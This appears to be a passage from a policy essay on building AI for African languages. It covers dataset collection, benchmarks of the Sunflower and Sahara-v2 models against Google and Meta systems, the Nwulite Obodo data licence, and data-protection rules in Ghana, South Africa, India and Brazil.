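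*AfriVoices-KE* (2026) describes about 3,000 hours of speech in five Kenyan languages: Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali. The team, led from Maseno University, recorded 4,777 native speakers. Local organisers helped the team deal with distrust, unreliable infrastructure and incompatible devices. A quarter of the recordings are of sentences read aloud. In the rest, speakers responded to pictures or written prompts in their own words, which captures more of the dialect and hesitation that a model will have to process in practice.

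Checking the recordings also takes a lot of work. *WAXAL* (2026) describes a collection covering languages from Akan to Malagasy, for which reviewers rejected 5.1% of the audio segments because of noise, cut-off speech or answers that did not match the picture. Two people independently checked more than 30% of the transcribed recordings, and their versions differed in 4.8% of characters, so even a perfect model would appear to make some mistakes when scored against these transcripts.

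*NaijaS2ST* (2026), on Nigerian languages, describes a cheaper method. Local coordinators ran the project over WhatsApp and recruited speakers mostly from their own universities, communities, families and friends. They checked three to five recordings per reader for the test data. People are more likely to trust a coordinator they know, but the method probably recruits too many students and city-dwellers.

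Collecting data locally does not guarantee local control over it. Google paid for WAXAL, and the Gates Foundation supports African Next Voices, a larger effort led by Maseno, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria. The African institutions in African Next Voices create and host their own recordings but release much of the data openly, so anyone can train on it. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) lists African Next Voices among the partner-created data for a speech recogniser that covers more than 1,600 languages. An African company that builds its own speech recogniser may therefore have to compete with a Meta model trained partly on African researchers' recordings.

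### Sunflower and Sahara against general models

Sunflower, the Ugandan system built on Alibaba's Qwen, is a good test of what a local team can do. To find text that was not on the web, Akera, Ouma and colleagues (*Sunflower*, 2025) scanned out-of-print books and schoolbooks, collected proverbs and dictionaries, and used software to transcribe more than 500 hours of talk shows from the radio station Simba FM. They then trained two versions of Qwen on about 750 million characters of text, and after that on examples of translations and helpful answers.

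The computing was cheap. The first stage of training the larger model took about eight hours on eight high-end chips, which would cost $192 at $3 per chip per hour. Failed attempts and later stages would add to this, but finding and cleaning the text must have cost far more.

To test the models, professional translators put 100 English sentences into each of 31 Ugandan languages. The scores below use chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a human one. A perfect match scores 1.

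| Model | Into English | Into Ugandan languages |
|---|---|---|
| Sunflower, larger version | 0.435 | 0.357 |
| Sunflower, smaller version | 0.419 | 0.366 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.408 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.354 | 0.235 |

Sunflower came first in 24 of the 31 languages. Its lead was clearest in translation into Ugandan languages, although Gemini slightly outscored the larger Sunflower model there on BLEU, which counts matching words and phrases. The unmodified Qwen model averaged 0.19 across both translation directions, compared with 0.40 for the larger Sunflower model, so most of Sunflower's skill came from the Ugandan training.

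In one example, a user asked in Acholi how to apply for a passport, and Sunflower gave instructions. ChatGPT mistook "lobo", the Acholi word for "country", for the name of a place and interpreted the question as asking how far away it was.

The larger Sunflower model did worse than GPT-4o on general knowledge, scoring 41.7% against 64.8% on multiple-choice questions in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili. A farmer might get a fluent but wrong answer from Sunflower. Akera and colleagues concentrated on translation and expect further training to narrow the gap.

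*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) is the best recent comparison of speech recognisers for African languages. Its authors work for Intron Health, which makes one of the recognisers tested, Sahara-v2. They compared it with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the largest version they tried of Meta's Omnilingual model, using spontaneous speech in 14 languages. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

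| Language | Sahara-v2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Meta's Omnilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sesotho | 19.5% | 34.6% | 42.1% |
| Igbo | 28.7% | 42.5% | 45.9% |
| Swahili | 7.1% | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| Luganda | 39.3% | 31.5% | 42.2% |
| Zulu | 25.6% | 23.7% | 20.2% |
| Average of all 14 | 23.8% | 32.1% | 32.2% |

Sahara-v2 performed best in nine languages, Google's model in Amharic, Hausa and Luganda, and Meta's in Xhosa and Zulu. The three were nearly equal in Swahili, which has many speakers and plenty of data, so a regional model seems to help most in languages where large companies have invested least.

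Intron has an interest in the result, and the way the researchers removed faulty recordings may have helped its product, Sahara-v2. For most of the test set, they looked for faults in recordings on which their best-performing model made unusually many errors. They listened to these before removing any, and kept about 90% of the total. But if that model was Sahara-v2, as the results suggest, this could have removed more of its failures than its rivals'. An independent group should repeat the test with recordings chosen without using any of the models being tested. Sahara-v2 also had an error rate of about 20% on sentences that contain numbers, which is a serious problem if the number is a dose or a price.

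General models built without local control are also improving quickly. In *AfriScience-MT* (2026), a test of scientific translation in six African languages, the best average score rose from 49.6 for Gemini 1.5 to 55.6 for Gemini 3.1. A newer model could overtake Sunflower and Sahara-v2, and the case for building locally would then rest more on control than on accuracy.

### The Nwulite Obodo licence

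Control over a dataset usually depends on its licence, which sets out what others may do with it. Okorie and Omino (2025), two lawyers, use an invented case to explain what is wrong with ordinary open licences. Four African friends and their collaborators build a collection of text in 20 languages, and their funder releases it under CC0, which lets anyone use it for any purpose. A global company turns the collection into a translation tool that local schools and start-ups cannot afford. The licence allows this, and the company profits first because it has the computers and money to do so.

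Okorie and Omino developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence with other researchers and launched it in Dakar in September 2024. Its terms depend on where the user is. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a guide from Omino's law centre in Nairobi, explains most of the steps:

1. The people who create a dataset record each person's contribution on a "split sheet". They also decide what they want from users in rich countries, which could be money, computing time, training or a role in the project.
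2. Anyone who wants the data checks which terms apply. Countries outside the World Bank's high-income group count as developing.
3. A user in a developing country pays nothing and may change the dataset and share it with others in developing countries. The user must credit the creators and keep the same licence. Before sending the data to a richer country, the user has to check the recipient's location.
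4. A user in a high-income country provides the payment or other benefit before using the data.
5. Anyone who breaks the terms loses the right to use the data, but can regain it by correcting the breach within 30 days.

The first dataset under the licence was DhoNam, a collection of speech in Dholuo, which about five million Kenyans speak. The contributors chose the licence after comparing ways of sharing their data in workshops at Maseno. According to *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026), DhoNam was still the only dataset under the licence in April 2026. Tarkowski wrote the assessment for the Mozilla Foundation, whose data-sharing projects had supported the licence's development.

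The licence's supporters disagree about whether it restricts commercial use. CIPIT's guide describes restrictions on where people may use the data commercially, whereas Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. A start-up in Nairobi that plans to sell a product should therefore get legal advice first.

### Whether companies would pay

Supporters of open data complained that the licence would restrict access to a common resource. It does make the data harder to use, because a company in a rich country has to contact the creators and agree on a benefit. Google might do this for Swahili but decide that Dholuo, with five million speakers, isn't worth the extra work. Dholuo speakers would then wait longer for software that works in their language. Tarkowski replies that the contact itself is useful because it forces companies to deal with people they would otherwise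 overlook.

Enforcement is the harder problem, because outsiders usually cannot see what data a finished model was trained on. The creators of a text dataset could plant a few invented sentences in it and check later whether a model reproduces them, but this would be harder with speech. The law may not help either, since Japan and Singapore broadly let companies copy lawfully obtained works for machine learning, so a company there might not need the licence. The licence's designers see outreach as part of the solution, and Tarkowski adds that it was not necessarily meant for large-scale use.

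Sorting users by national income also produces odd results. Alibaba owes nothing, because China is still just below the high-income threshold, but a Nigerian researcher at a Canadian university would have to pay. If China crosses the threshold next July, the licence's five-year grace period could protect Chinese companies from infringement claims until 2032. Lelapa AI's Esethu licence, which the Nwulite Obodo licence inspired, separates users in Africa from everyone else, a group that would include Alibaba but also a small start-up in Bangladesh.

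The licence is most useful for data that a company cannot easily collect itself. A community that holds the only large set of recordings in its language has something to bargain with. If much of the same speech is already in an open collection, a company can use that and ignore the licence.

### What a government can require

Governments can do more than a dataset's creators because they buy a great deal and can impose fines. In *Bias-Mitigated AI as a Foundation for Resilient and Effective Health Systems* (2026), Barbosa da Silva, Birminghamm and colleagues note that Latin American and Caribbean countries import most of their medical devices and do not calibrate them locally. The researchers, many of whom work for the Pan American Health Organization, want regulators to promote local validation and to require makers of high-risk tools to report accuracy for each group of patients. They also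 want public buyers to require fairness and transparency in their contracts. Each country would have to write these recommendations into its own rules.

Local validation before purchase can be fairly simple. Ghana's health ministry could keep a set of mammograms that the supplier has never seen, run the model on them and refuse to buy it if it misses too many cancers. But the set has to contain enough cancers to estimate the model's sensitivity precisely. If it contains 100 and the model finds 85, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 92%. In a population where 5 women in 1,000 have a detectable cancer, finding 100 would mean screening 20,000 women. Most ministries would use confirmed cases from hospital archives instead. These tumours tend to be larger and easier to see, so the test would probably overestimate the model's sensitivity.

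Arnold Kavaarpuo, who heads Ghana's Data Protection Commission, wants public contracts to guarantee audits, portability (the ability to take data out in a usable form) and a real chance to change supplier. AIthropology Lab's *Radar — Accra and the struggle to build African AI* (2026) reports his speech at a summit in September. He also said that regulation can't have much effect on a company until it is established in the country and has a tax presence there. A regulator in Accra may struggle to collect a fine from a company whose staff and bank accounts are all in California.

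Limits on data transfer work best when they apply before the data leave the country. Kavaarpuo chairs a group of African data protection authorities that is drafting common rules. One option is an adequacy decision, which approves a destination country because its laws protect people well enough. Another is a set of standard contract terms that the recipient must accept. At the same summit, Naa Adoley Azu of the Institute for AI Policy and Governance said that keeping data in a local data centre does little for sovereignty if institutions cannot audit the centre, learn how others reuse the data or stop a particular use.

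Governments can also share the cost of computing. A university that needs expensive chips for one week in five could share them with four others. Gavi's *The Global South Needs to Own Its AI Revolution* proposes that countries share computing in this way, with some hosting data centres and others smaller processing sites. India has a national programme. In late 2025, its government said researchers and start-ups could use more than 38,000 AI chips for about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. The programme makes access cheaper, but India still depends on foreign companies for the chips.

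### What is in force in South Africa, India and Brazil

South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy on April 10, 2026 and gave the public two months to comment, but it has since retracted the draft. Later in April, the news site News24 found that several of the academic journals cited in the draft were "completely fictitious", according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026), which attributes the references to AI.

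Communications minister Solly Malatsi confirmed the errors and withdrew the draft on April 26. He said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the policy's credibility, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (SAnews, 2026). The formal withdrawal followed on June 12. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that Malatsi has promised a new draft by March 2027. The public will not see it before then, an official said in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026), and the Cabinet has to approve it first.

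This document was clearly unsound even though it was written locally. Local scrutiny worked rather well, since South African journalists found the false references within weeks of publication and the minister acted quickly. But South Africa wants to set its own terms for foreign suppliers, and it will probably have no final policy until well after March.

South Africa does have a data protection law, fully enforceable since July 2021. It restricts transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection and limits decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. Patients therefore already have some protection, whatever happens to the AI policy.

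Only part of India's 2023 data protection law is in force. Under a timetable the government published in November 2025, most of companies' duties begin in May 2027, when the government will also gain the power to block transfers of personal data to countries it names. India's AI governance guidelines, also from November 2025, are voluntary.

Brazil's data protection law took effect in 2020, and since August 2025 companies that rely on standard contract clauses to send personal data abroad have had to use the regulator's wording.

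None of these three data laws requires a hospital to test an imported model on local patients. They protect personal data and do not regulate how well a model detects cancer in mammograms. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy cannot require such testing either, because it does not bind member states.

### Foreign models, foreign clouds and small markets

Sceptics of technological sovereignty can point out that Sunflower is a Chinese model with Ugandan training, and that local developers mostly rent foreign cloud services. *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* (Moloto, 2026) cites research at a South African university that found foreign vendors provide 80% to 90% of Africa's cloud services. On this view, a model that a government calls "sovereign" may only shift the country's dependence to somewhere less visible.

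Some developers have responded by building models from scratch. In October 2026 the South African start-up Vambo AI released MORENA, an open-weight model for 12 African languages, English and French, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026). It has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, and is about a twentieth the size of the larger Sunflower model. Small models cost less to run but tend to do worse on factual questions. Lelapa's even smaller InkubaLM scored 24% on the same knowledge test as Sunflower, no better than guessing among four answers.

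A team that owns its training data can replace its foreign base model. *AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kinds of text to adapt models from Meta, Google and Alibaba to 20 African languages. Of the factors the study varied, the mix of training data affected the gains most. If Alibaba stopped releasing new versions of Qwen, Sunbird AI, the organisation behind Sunflower, could use its scanned books and radio transcripts to retrain another company's model. Without those texts, it would have to start almost from nothing.

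The AfriqueLLM team worked in Canada, in Germany and at Microsoft, and used up to 64 high-end chips. Few African universities could match that computing power, so a model for African languages is not necessarily built in Africa.

Small markets are a harder problem. Suppose a good speech recogniser costs $500,000 to build for any language, and one speaker in 1,000 will pay for it. A language with 100 million speakers has 100,000 customers, who would each have to pay $5 to cover the cost. For a language with five million speakers, the price would be $100, which few people in rural Kenya could afford. That price would be as high for a local company as for Google, so someone probably has to subsidise the smaller languages.

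Pooling money across countries could help. *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo have partnered with the GSMA, the mobile phone industry's trade body, to extend Nigeria's approach to language models across the continent. *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that another new programme, LINGUA Africa, has selected 26 projects that cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages. Both programmes are too recent to judge.

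National rules can hinder such cooperation. Reginald Ankrah told the Accra summit that institutions in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire had developed a health system together, but that it met incompatible regulations when it crossed the border. Strict limits on data transfer may keep patients' records from hospitals in neighbouring countries as well as from American companies. Common African rules on data transfer would ease this problem if governments adopt them.

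### Which languages, and which government

A national model can leave people out just as a foreign one can. In Mali, the team that recorded Bambara for African Next Voices worked fairly close to the capital and deliberately limited the range of accents to make training easier. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) also reports an imbalance between men and women, which it attributes to cultural and security constraints. Software trained on these recordings could work poorly for women from regions far from the capital.

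Sunflower's developers tried harder than most to include small languages, but they could test only 31 of Uganda's roughly 40 languages because they couldn't find professional translators for the rest. Their volunteers found that the model sometimes answered Dopadhola messages in Acholi, a related language for which it had more data. Being nearby helped the team find and correct such faults, because it could ask speakers to try to break the system. A ministry could refuse to pay for a "national" model until its developers publish results for each language.

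Better language software also makes it easier to spy on people. Software that transcribes talk radio in ten Ugandan languages could be adapted to transcribe opposition politicians' phone calls. There is no sign that Sunbird AI's work has been used this way, but there is demand for such surveillance. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan officers read the messages of the opposition politician Bobi Wine, which Huawei denied.

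National ownership of a model is not a safeguard against repression. Supporters of local models can fairly reply that a repressive government does not need a local developer, as that case suggests, and that refusing to build a model for farmers would not stop the police from buying one. Still, governments tend to exempt themselves from the rules they write. India's data protection law, for example, lets the government exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order. The audit rights that Kavaarpuo wants over foreign suppliers would protect Ghanaians better if an independent body could also use them against Ghana's police.
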